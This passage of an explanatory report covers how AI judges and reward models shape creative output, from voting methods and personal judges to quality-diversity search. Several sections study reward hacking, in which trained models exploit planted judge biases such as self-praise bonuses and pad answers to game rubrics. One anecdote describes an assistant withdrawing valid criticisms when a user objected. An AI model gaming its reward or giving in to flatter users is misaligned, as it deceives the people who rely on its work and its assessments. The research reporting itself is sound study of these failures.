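|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward | Never | Always | Never |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 20% | 30% |
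| Proportional method | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Leader's first answer | Always | Never | Never |

The satire wins the Borda count with 110 points, compared with 105 for the ghost story and 85 for the memoir. The maximal lottery picks the memoir more often than the satire, although fewer readers rank the memoir first. The Leader chooses the ghost story, and the Follower responds with the memoir, which 60 of the 100 readers prefer to the ghost story.

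Pásztor and colleagues point out that a user who keeps asking for another answer can move through the whole cycle. When the three groups are equal, the user sees their favourite within two answers 67 per cent of the time, and always within three. With independent draws from the maximal lottery, the user sees it within two answers 56 per cent of the time and within three 70 per cent of the time. But a system that drew at random and never repeated a work would do as well as the Follower, so this example is a weak argument for the method.

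The experiments are better evidence. A preference model favoured the Follower's revisions over the Leader's drafts in about 60 per cent of comparisons, while a Nash-trained model's drafts did not improve when it revised them. Training a model to revise therefore seems to help, at least as measured by another model. But it requires a second round of writing, and in a larger test revisions followed checkable instructions 61.9 per cent of the time, compared with 71.7 per cent for first drafts.

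### Experts, groups and individuals

A publisher could give more weight to the judges she trusts. Suppose that one of two stories really is better, and that each judge independently picks it with a known probability *p*. Each vote then multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen story by *p*/(1 − *p*). The logarithms of these factors add up, so the best weight for a vote is

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

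An editor who is right 80 per cent of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and a reader who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41. The editor can outvote three such readers but not four.

This calculation needs a way to tell who was right. Later outcomes could show this for judges of research experiments, but people dispute what the correct answer is for stories. Critics who trained together also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of them deserve less than ten times the weight of one. Weighting changes how much each judge's preferences count, but not how the model combines them. A reward model trained on weighted votes still approximates a Borda count, and a panel of distinguished critics can settle on the story that none of them dislikes.

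Developers can also train a separate reward model for each group of people with similar tastes. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers usually form these groups from demographic information or from patterns in people's choices. The system can then show several answers, write a compromise, or use the model that best matches the person asking. However, each model learns from fewer comparisons, and the system may serve a reader worse than before if her taste differs from her assigned group's.

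A judge can model one person's taste instead of a group's. Few people will supply enough choices to train a whole model, so most methods describe each person as a mixture of a few shared tastes and estimate the mixture from a handful of choices. Someone willing to rate thousands of examples can have a judge trained on their ratings alone.

### TIGER, a judge for each researcher

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained judges of this kind for research ideas. They collected 400 requests that people had submitted to a research tool and had five language models each propose one idea per request. Two researchers (PhD holders or students) and three other raters, all language models, then rated all 2,000 ideas. The two researchers gave each idea a single mark from −2 to 2, while the language models scored six qualities, including novelty and feasibility.

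Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each rater's marks for 320 of the requests and tested it on the other 80. The table shows how often different reward models ranked two ideas in the same order as each human researcher.

| Researcher | Their own reward model | The other researcher's | Those of the three language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4–67.1% |
| Second | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8–62.0% |

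Each researcher's own model did best, but the other researcher's came close, so the models seem to have learned mostly taste that the two people share. The personal advantage may be smaller than the table suggests, because the team used the same 80 requests to choose which version of each model to keep. The comparison with the language models' judges is also uneven, since those judges were given a literature review as input and the human researchers' judges were not.

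In the second stage, a smaller language model learned to propose ideas that the judge would score highly. It wrote eight ideas for each request and received this reward for each:

$$R = s_{\text{taste}} - (\text{five quality penalties}) - (\text{format penalty}) - (\text{length penalty})$$

Another model rewrote each idea in plain language before the personal judge scored it for taste, so that boastful wording wouldn't earn extra reward. A general-purpose judge applied the quality penalties, marking ideas down if they misrepresented earlier work or were unoriginal, impractical, unimportant or incoherent.

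Each rater then compared ideas from their own trained model with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model, without knowing which was which. The first researcher preferred their own model's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the second in 17 of 30. Their combined rate was 60 per cent, and choosing at random would produce a rate at least that high about 8 per cent of the time. The three language-model raters preferred their own trained models in 57 to 68 per cent of 76 comparisons each.

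A model could beat GPT-4.1 without producing ideas that suit one person in particular, so Gu and colleagues had each language-model rater choose between ideas from its own trained model and ideas from another rater's. The raters preferred their own model's ideas in 128 of 180 comparisons (71 per cent), which is good evidence that the method can separate one language model's preferences from another's. The human researchers did not take this test, so the experiment doesn't show whether either would prefer ideas tailored to them over ideas tailored to the other.

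For one language-model rater, GPT-5.6 Terra, the full system beat a version whose reward left out the personal judge in 67 per cent of comparisons, and a version whose reward left out the general quality judge in 91 per cent. The personal judge helped, but only alongside ordinary checks on quality. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so a researcher's preference for an idea doesn't show that it would have led to good research.

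### Can something that pleases everyone have taste?

An essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argues that AI will never have taste. It defines taste as finding most things intolerable, which is the rejection account from the start of this report. It argues that AI companies' products can't be that intolerant because they must please everyone, and that an assistant that praises spring to one user and autumn to another likes neither. As evidence, it describes how Claude Fable 5.2 found five flaws in the essay, then withdrew all five when the writer objected.

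Blandness and giving in to whoever is asking have different causes, but the argument combines them. Averaging can produce blandness, as the Borda result shows, but it doesn't make a model give in to whoever is asking. A reward model trained on pooled votes gives a story the same score for every user, and can give most stories low scores. The anecdote about Fable comes from a single conversation, and the five criticisms may have deserved to be withdrawn. A better test would have many people argue against both sound and unsound verdicts, and count how often the model gives up each kind.

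The essay's commercial argument is about incentives, and the essay concedes that AI is not intrinsically incapable of taste. One reader replied that the essay had in effect explained how to build an AI with taste. Small magazines already support themselves by selling to readers who want a demanding editor, so a company could presumably sell a demanding judge to people who choose it.

Personal judges avoid averaging but only partly escape the objection. TIGER's reward models don't change while they score ideas, so a polite complaint can't change how they score. Yet a company that gives each customer a personal judge still tells everyone what they already like, and the system as a whole has no taste of its own. It can apply a researcher's taste without ever challenging it, whereas a good editor sometimes changes a writer's mind. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what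 people see and reinforce their existing views, and note calls to limit it.

The objection is weakest against a system led by one editor. Such a system can reject work that most readers would enjoy, and it can apply the same standard to everybody. But it lacks the consent of the people whose preferences it overrides. This matters little for a magazine, because readers who dislike the editor's choices can buy another one. It matters much more when people can't easily leave, as when one system screens every application for a research grant. In that case, a proportional method or a vote is easier to justify than a single editor, even if its choices are duller.

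A single editor also has blind spots. If she knows little about comic writing, the system will neglect it too. A publisher could appoint several editors with different tastes and let each fill a fixed share of the pages without a vote. This would protect distinctive work from averaging and widen the range of what the magazine prints, but readers would still have to accept the publisher's choice of editors.

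## What happens when a system is optimised against an imperfect judge

Whether the magazine follows one editor or a panel, its program will usually train on a cheaper stand-in for them, such as a reward model or a language model with a rubric. Every stand-in makes mistakes, and a program that learns to produce whatever scores highest will find the kinds of work the stand-in overrates and keep producing them.

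In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that becomes a target. In machine learning, it appears as overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. The arithmetic of selection applies to any system that keeps its highest scorers, including an evolving population, but the experiments in this section tested single language or image models.

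### The best of many drafts

The simplest way to optimise against a judge is best-of-*n* selection. A model writes *n* drafts, the judge marks them, and the system keeps the one with the highest mark. Suppose each mark is the draft's true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error vary by the same amount. On average, half of the winner's lead in marks over a typical draft is error. Choosing from more drafts still helps, because the winner's quality rises along with the error.

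Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the average draft has a quality of 5 points, and both quality and the judge's error follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 point. One draft in a thousand is worthless but contains a trick, such as a line praising the draft's originality, that leads the judge to give it about 12 points. The chance that a batch of n drafts contains at least one of these is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

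| Drafts | Divergence | Winner's average mark | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 12.0 | 0.0 |

The divergence column shows how far selection has moved the printed stories from what the model ordinarily writes. Let *u* be a draft's rank by mark, from 0 for the lowest the model would produce to 1 for the highest. Selection makes a draft of rank *u* more common by a factor of $nu^{n-1}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of that factor among the winners:

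$$D=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula assumes that ties are negligible. It has no term for the judge, so it measures how strong the selection is, not how much harm it does. If the judge were accurate, a divergence of 5.91 would be welcome.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the damage in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller ones on its verdicts, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. At first both scores rose. With more optimisation, the large model's score peaked and fell while the smaller model's kept climbing. With *d* for the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the large model's score under best-of-*n* selection and reinforcement learning:

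$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha'-\beta'\ln d)$$

The first constant in each curve sets the early gain, and the second determines how soon errors overtake it. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.25, the peak would come at *d* = 2, which is a divergence of 4, or about 150 drafts. The language models of 2022 were much weaker than today's, but studies from 2026 found the same rise and fall with rubrics.

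### A bias planted on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which mistakes a judge makes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known mistake. One judge marked answers against a rubric, and a second added half a point whenever it detected a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a set format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself.

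A small language model was trained on two collections of tasks with each of the four biases. In six of the eight runs it learned to exploit the bias, starting between steps 68 and 478. Training on health questions without any bonus raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

The model tended to start exploiting a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the bonus for particular words at about step 116, but the bonus for self-praise only at about step 478. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but a plausible explanation is that as the model learns to answer well, it also produces more of whatever accompanies good answers. A judge biased toward vivid images might therefore be easy to exploit, since good stories often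 contain them.

### When the judge misreads the rubric

Grading with a rubric can fail because the judge gives credit for a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using medical and scientific questions. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

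Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give credit. They calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, therefore, most of the new credit the weak judge gave the model was false. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise on the medical questions, so the problem wasn't limited to small models.

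The false credit took three forms, which were about equally common. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, filled in a point the answer never made, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. A magazine's judge could make the first mistake by crediting any surprising ending when the criterion is "the ending is surprising and earlier details prepare for it". The strong judge gave about a seventh as much false credit as the weak one, split among the three forms in almost the same proportions.

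In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the decline during training. They used GPT-4o-mini's grades as the training reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per word, also graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the score from Sonnet fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46 per cent at step 600.

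The two judges' scores moved in opposite directions, which is good evidence of overoptimisation because a judge that was only stricter by a fixed amount would have produced a lower curve of the same shape. However, the stronger judge could also have become less accurate as the answers changed. Late in the science run, every answer reached the maximum length, so some of the decline may come from answers being cut off. Writing until the limit is still a fault that the training judge failed to discourage.

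### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical model trained by the strong judge, which agreed with the panel on 92 per cent of criteria. The panel compared the model's answers before and after training. It preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't.

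The panel also marked five qualities from 1 to 7 without a rubric. Four of them, and the overall mark, changed as follows:

| Mark given without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular things. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted material carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share they met of the criteria on errors and unwanted material fell slightly. Answers became 2.8 times as long and made more false claims. The magazine's original four-line rubric has the same weakness, because only its line about clichés, with a tenth of the weight,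 concerns a fault.

This reversal is striking, but the judges without rubrics were still instructed to count false claims and to mark a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The experiment therefore compares two standards, and these instructions penalise what the rubrics had encouraged. The instructions are easier to defend as a standard for medical advice.

All the judges in this comparison were models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and scientific experts, and it matched the experts' pass-or-fail decisions about as well as experts usually match one another's. But they checked only judgements on single criteria, for answers from older models. The check supports the findings about misread rubrics more than it supports the 78.4 per cent figure, because no doctor compared the trained model's answers with the original model's.

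### Showy phrases in machine fiction

Fiction's version of the overlong answer is the phrase that joins words with no ordinary connection. Language models that companies promote for creative writing fill their stories with such phrases. A typical sentence might be "The kitchen tasted of unsent letters." The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist described the pattern in a 2025 essay called *hydrogen jukeboxes*, after a phrase of this kind in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl."

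A reader who sees only that sentence may well enjoy it, because it is unexpected, hints at a hidden sorrow, and seems to show effort. Its faults appear only with more reading. The letters may have no part in the story, the hallway may be described with a similar sad image, and the next ten stories may have kitchens like this one. A rater who makes one quick comparison between two short passages notices the sentence's appeal but misses these faults.

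This makes preference training a plausible cause, but the link is an inference. Companies rarely publish the comparisons they train on, and the phrases could also come from published poetry, other models' writing, or prompts that ask for something "literary". *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarises a 2025 study that suggests the opposite. It found that annotators tend to favour text to which a model already assigns high probability before preference training, which ought to encourage conventional phrases. A good test would be to train two copies of a model, only one of them on preferences, and count the phrases in each copy's output. Readers could also judge the same stories on first reading and again after reading twenty more.

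*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that training on one aspect of a story can harm the whole. The researchers trained small models to write fiction against a single criterion each, such as plot coherence or character development. The stories improved steadily on that criterion for 200 steps, but their overall quality, as another model judged it, peaked near step 100 and then fell. Some models trained on a fixed rubric also repeated phrases more often and occasionally put foreign words into English stories. These experiments show that training against a judge can give a model bad stylistic habits, but they don't show that this particular habit arose that way.

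### Good stories that are all alike

Marking each story separately doesn't measure how varied the stories are. A magazine could print twelve stories that each deserve 8 out of 10, all about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter from his dead wife. This narrowing of a system's outputs to a few similar kinds is called mode collapse. It can occur even if every mark is correct, so a more accurate judge won't necessarily prevent it.

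The usual penalty for moving far from the original model might seem to protect variety. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is how often the original model writes story *y*, *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model writes lighthouse stories and railway stories equally often, and they earn rewards of 0.80 and 0.75. With *β* = 0.01, the trained model will write $e^5$, or about 148, lighthouse stories for every railway story. The penalty keeps railway stories from disappearing entirely, but the small difference in reward still reduces them to less than 1% of the model's output.

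The term comes from an older kind of image generator, which learns by trying to fool a second network that compares its images with real photographs. The generator can fool this judge with a few convincing images as well as with many. In *Do GANs Actually Learn the Distribution?* (2017), Arora and Zhang tested face generators by drawing batches of images and looking for near-duplicates. A batch of about 400 faces had an even chance of containing a near-duplicate pair. If all its faces were equally likely, such a generator could make only about 115,000 of them, a limit that inspecting single faces would not have revealed.

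Skobelev and colleagues apply a similar idea to text. They calculate the chance that two of a model's answers to the same prompt match, then divide it by the same chance for the people the model should imitate. Suppose people choose equally among four endings, so that two people match 25 per cent of the time. A model that picks one ending 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent matches itself 52 per cent of the time. The ratio is about 2.1, so the model's answers have roughly half the variety of people's. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers are more varied than people's.

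On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of four language models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples of real respondents' answers brought all four within 10 per cent of the human level. On programming problems, two of the models started out more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning brought them closer to the human level.

They conclude that fine-tuning has no built-in tendency toward sameness and can also leave outputs too varied. The mathematics supports this, but their clearest example of too much variety after training comes from small models that learned an artificial language from scratch. The larger models with overly varied outputs already had them before fine-tuning. All these models were also trained to copy examples, not to raise a judge's score. In the fiction experiments, training on a fixed rubric did make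 the model's word choice more predictable.

Copying examples works when there is existing work to imitate. The magazine could match the variety of its past issues by copying them, but a publisher who wants original work has no sample of next year's stories to copy.

### Telling excellent work from good work

Zhang and colleagues argue that a judge needs to be accurate mainly about the best outputs. Their formula shows why when the reward is an output's rank by the judge's marks, from 0 for the original model's lowest-marked output to 1 for its highest. With *β* = 0.1, which applies about as much pressure as choosing the best of nine drafts, 63 per cent of the trained model's outputs come from the top tenth and less than 1 per cent from the bottom half, so mistakes in ordering poor work hardly matter. However, the top tenth is based on the judge's marks, so it can include poor work that the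 judge overrates.

GPT-4.1 sharpened the rubrics by comparing two strong answers and writing a criterion that distinguished them. In one medical case, two answers tied until it added a requirement to mention urgent imaging. After several rounds with varied answers, the rubrics identified the better of two strong answers 47.9 per cent of the time, up from 40.3 per cent at the start. Ties counted as wrong, so these figures aren't directly comparable with guessing, but the rubrics still often failed to identify the better answer.

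The benefit in training was larger. The health model's win rate against a strong reference model rose from 21.7 to 34.4 per cent, and the finance model's from 37.2 to 49.6 per cent. Overoptimisation still occurred, but later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, though scores on two professional benchmarks also improved.

### Changing what earns the reward

A fixed rubric gives the model a fixed set of weaknesses to exploit. Yang and colleagues use rubric dropout, which ignores a random selection of the criteria at each training step. Suppose two answers each lead their rivals by 4 points, one by winning a single criterion worth 4 and the other by winning four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of counting, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead has a standard deviation of 2 and the second only 1, so an answer that exploits a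 single criterion gets a less reliable training signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as a plausible but unproven explanation.

Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on medical questions, and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science. The peak scores barely changed, so dropout mainly slowed the decline. Dropping related criteria together helped further. If two criteria measure nearly the same thing, independent dropout at 50 per cent removes both only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and still rewards the same trick.

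Motwani and colleagues instead added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the weight. They also replaced marks with comparisons among the model's current stories, so a trick that every story uses gives none of them an advantage. The table shows how often each trained model's stories beat the original model's on two fiction tests, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

| Training reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing V3 |
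|---|---|---|
| Marks, whole rubric | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Marks, random criteria dropped | 65.7% | 55.4% |
| Marks, criteria added in stages | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Comparisons, whole rubric | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Comparisons, criteria added in stages | 73.9% | 69.3% |

For fiction, most of the improvement came from comparing stories. Adding criteria in stages made little difference by itself, and dropout helped on one test but not the other. On health questions the pattern reversed, perhaps because it is easier to judge whether an answer lists side effects than whether a plot works.

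This study is also the only one of these rubric experiments in which people judged a trained model's output. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the full method's stories to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time. They didn't compare the full method with training on a fixed rubric, so their judgements show that the method improved the stories, but not that changing the criteria caused the improvement.

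The magazine could also alternate between two editors' preferences, which none of these experiments tried. If it switched at random from step to step, the average signal would be the same as if it had pooled their preferences, so the results could again be bland. Longer turns might preserve the editors' differences, but each editor could undo the other's work.

### Attacking the rubric first

Another remedy is to look for weaknesses in the rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad answer that earns full marks. If a separate judge confirms the fault, a third model revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, a rubric that checked only the capital accepted an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed the city in Asia. Similarly, a shopping list would meet the magazine's criterion "the strongest feeling stays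 unsaid" because it expresses no feeling at all.

Across nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the first drafts and 74.0 per cent for rubrics refined by the method in *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy was only 71.7 per cent when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing out the bad answer.

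Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They did well even when the scoring corrected for length and formatting, which is indirect evidence that they relied less on padding. But nobody tracked whether their quality later declined, and most of the paired answers concerned mathematics, code, factual knowledge or safety. The repair also depends on a judge that can recognise the fault, so it won't correct strained metaphors if the judge scores them highly.

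### Stopping early and accepting good enough

Stopping training at the right moment can help more than changing the reward. In the science experiment in *Rubric Dropout*, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5 per cent without dropout, while the score with dropout averaged 57.4 per cent late in training. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training score never shows the peak.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that doesn't need a stronger judge. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, collect its answers, and calculate the probability the same model assigns to them with and without the rubric. As the model learns the rubric, the gap between the two probabilities narrows. When it stops narrowing, further training has probably stopped helping. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

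The signal can detect only one of the two kinds of rubric failure. When the strong judge trained the medical model, the gap kept narrowing until near the end, yet the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric. To catch omissions in the rubric, a developer needs occasional judgements from people or models that aren't following it.

A system can also limit how strongly it selects for high scores. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of a model's ordinary outputs instead of taking the highest scorer. If a share *p* of ordinary outputs contain a trick, the chance of choosing one is at most *p*/*q*. In the earlier example, one draft in a thousand contained a trick, so a magazine choosing from the top tenth would print a trick story at most one time in a hundred. The average quality would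 be about 6.2, close to the best result in the table, and the magazine would print a wider range of stories than if it always took the highest scorer.

Choosing at random from the top tenth means the magazine will often pass over its best draft. The guarantee also depends on tricks being rare to begin with. If a model has already trained for months against the same judge, half its drafts may contain tricks, and the random choice will usually be one of those.

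## Searching for many good results instead of one best

The magazine gets some variety as a side effect of choosing at random from its top tenth. Quality-diversity search aims for variety directly by keeping the best example found of each of many kinds and breeding new candidates from that collection, called the archive. Most systems in this section evolve populations of pictures, robot controllers or texts, in which order comes from repeated selection without an overall plan. The last two instead choose training tasks for learning agents.

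### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder, a website from the University of Central Florida, let visitors breed pictures (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, *Picbreeder*, 2011). A visitor chose the pictures they liked from a set, and the program produced varied copies of those. The visitor repeated this for as many rounds as they wanted, then published a result. A small network drew each picture, and the breeding algorithm could add parts to that network, so pictures could become more complex over time.

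People who breed pictures alone usually tire after 10 to 20 generations. Picbreeder addressed this with branching, which let anyone continue from a picture that someone else had published. By 2011, users had published over 7,000 pictures from a total of more than 140,000 generations. That averages about 20 generations per picture, but a picture at the end of a long chain builds on the work of everyone earlier in the chain.

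Branching also avoids having to combine the judgements of people who disagree. Secretan and colleagues note that earlier systems pooled their users' votes, and that conflicting preferences can lead to mediocre results. On Picbreeder, each user followed their own branch, so a picture could be developed further even if only one person found it interesting.

Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's creators, describes in a set of workshop slides how he found a picture of a car while looking for more alien faces. He had started from a picture of an alien's face, and he and Joel Lehman explain in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that the alien's eyes became the car's wheels. Anyone who had scored the early pictures by their resemblance to a car would probably have discarded the face.

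This is one anecdote, from someone whose theory it supports. Brian Woolley and Stanley ran a better test in 2011 by setting finished pictures as targets for the same kind of evolutionary algorithm. It generally failed to reproduce the more complex ones. A better measure of resemblance might have helped, but the result suggests that specifying the target picture was not enough to reach it.

### When a goal hides the path to it

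Lehman and Stanley argue that the steps toward a distant goal often don't resemble the goal. A search that scores candidates by their resemblance to the goal will then reject the ones it needs to pass through. Researchers call such a problem deceptive. For example, if the corridor that heads toward a maze's exit is a dead end, a robot must first move away from the exit to reach it.

Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal while it searches. It favours candidates whose behaviour differs most from what the search has already seen:

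$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here *x* is a candidate's behaviour, such as where a robot ends up in the maze, and $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier ones. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end scores close to zero, while one that reaches an unexplored corridor scores high. The search stops when a robot happens to reach the exit.

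In a 2011 paper, *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a deceptive maze. Evolution that rewarded closeness to the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search solved it in 39. Novelty search also did well at making a simulated two-legged robot walk. According to lecture slides from RL-VS, a virtual school on reinforcement learning, this is because once the archive contains the easy behaviours, such as falling over, a robot has to do something harder, such as walking, to count as new. Novelty has to be measured by behaviour for this to work, since varying a robot's internal settings may not change what it does, as noted in slides hosted by OpenAI.

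Direct goals can still work. Researchers successfully trained neural cellular automata to grow a chosen picture by aiming straight for it, because the algorithm could calculate how each small change in the weights would affect the error. Deception therefore depends on the search method as well as the goal. It is most likely to matter when the search is guided only by a score and the early steps don't raise that score.

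The main objection to novelty search is that it can waste effort. A walled maze has a limited number of places for a robot to end up, so a search that keeps looking for new ones will eventually find the exit. There are far more possible poems. Ten traits with five levels each give almost 10 million kinds of poem, most of them probably bad, and novelty search would also count every string of random letters as new. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, note that novelty search does not work well when the space of behaviours is very large, and that researchers have often combined it with a measure of performance.

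### MAP-Elites, step by step

Mouret and Clune's own algorithm, MAP-Elites, makes candidates compete on quality, but only against others of the same kind. A designer first chooses a measure of quality and a few traits that matter, then divides the range of each trait into intervals. The result is a grid in which each cell stands for one kind of result. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Create some random candidates, measure their quality and traits, and put each in the matching cell. If several belong in one cell, keep the best.
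2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a varied copy of the candidate in it.
3. Measure the copy's quality and traits to find the cell where it belongs.
4. If that cell is empty, or the copy is better than the candidate there, store the copy. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until time runs out or the archive is good enough.

Suppose the magazine sorts poems by tone (sad or comic) and length (short or long), and a judge scores each one out of ten. The search starts with a short sad poem that scored 6 and a long comic one that scored 5.

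In the first update, the program picks the short sad poem and lengthens it. The new poem rambles and scores only 3, but no other poem is both long and sad, so the program keeps it. In the second update, the program picks this poem and rewrites it as a mock elegy. The result is long and comic and scores 7, so it replaces the long comic poem that scored 5. In the third update, the program cuts the mock elegy down to a short sad poem that scores 5. That cell already holds a poem that scored 6, so the program discards the new one.

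| | Short, sad | Long, sad | Short, comic | Long, comic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | – | – | 5 | 11 |
| After the first update | 6 | 3 | – | 5 | 14 |
| After the second | 6 | 3 | – | 7 | 16 |
| After the third | 6 | 3 | – | 7 | 16 |

A program that kept only its single best poem would have rejected the rambling one, which scored 3 when the best scored 6, and would not have reached the mock elegy by this route. In the third update, the program discarded a poem worth 5 while keeping one worth 3, because it never compared the two.

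The last column is the QD score, the usual measure of such a search. It adds up the best quality found in each cell:

$$\text{QD score}=\sum_{i}\ \max_{x\,\in\,C_i} J(x)$$

where $C_i$ is a cell and *J* is quality. The score rises when the search fills an empty cell or improves an occupied one. Some cells may stay empty for ever, either because nothing of that kind can exist or because the search never finds it.

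Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches did, apparently because a good candidate for one cell often descends from a candidate in another. They call their paper a preliminary draft and warn that its data may change. According to *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a page from the French research laboratory Loria, Meta has since used MAP-Elites to find prompts that attack its Llama 3 model, and Google has used it in AlphaEvolve, a system that looks for new mathematical results.

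The grid can hold only a few traits, because each extra one multiplies the number of cells. In *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites Algorithm*, Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) instead divide the space into a chosen number of regions, however many traits there are. This keeps the archive small, but each region then covers a wider mix of poems.

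MAP-Elites also has to test many candidates. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) suggests reducing the number by using what the best candidates have in common. The best candidates of each kind, which the paper calls elites, tend to come from a small part of the space of possible designs even when they are very different, so a search can concentrate there. This matters most when people are the judges, because a run of 2,000 updates requires 2,000 readings, which few editors would complete.

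### Learning what counts as different

Each candidate must be judged on both how good it is and what kind it is. A simulator can measure a robot's speed and height. For pictures and poems, defining the kinds can be as hard as defining quality, because a designer may not know in advance which differences people will care about.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn these differences from comparisons. An evaluator looks at three results and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. A model gives each result a position *z* in a space with a few dimensions, and training adjusts the positions to match the answers. If the evaluator says that the second result is more similar, the loss is

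$$\text{loss}=\max\big(0,\ m+D(z_1,z_2)-D(z_1,z_3)\big)$$

where *D* is distance and *m* is a margin. Suppose *m* is 0.1. If the similar pair is 0.2 apart and the other pair 0.5, the loss is zero. If those distances are the other way round, it is 0.4, and training moves the first two results closer together and the third away. The dimensions of this space then serve as the traits in MAP-Elites. Because early results tend to be poor, the researchers collect new judgements as the search improves and retrain the model.

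The first tests of the method used a simulated robot arm and a robot in a maze, where the true differences between results are differences in position. A computer answered in place of people by calculating which positions were closer. The table gives QD scores, scaled to 100, for everything each search found.

| How the search knows what is different | Robot arm | Maze |
|---|---|---|
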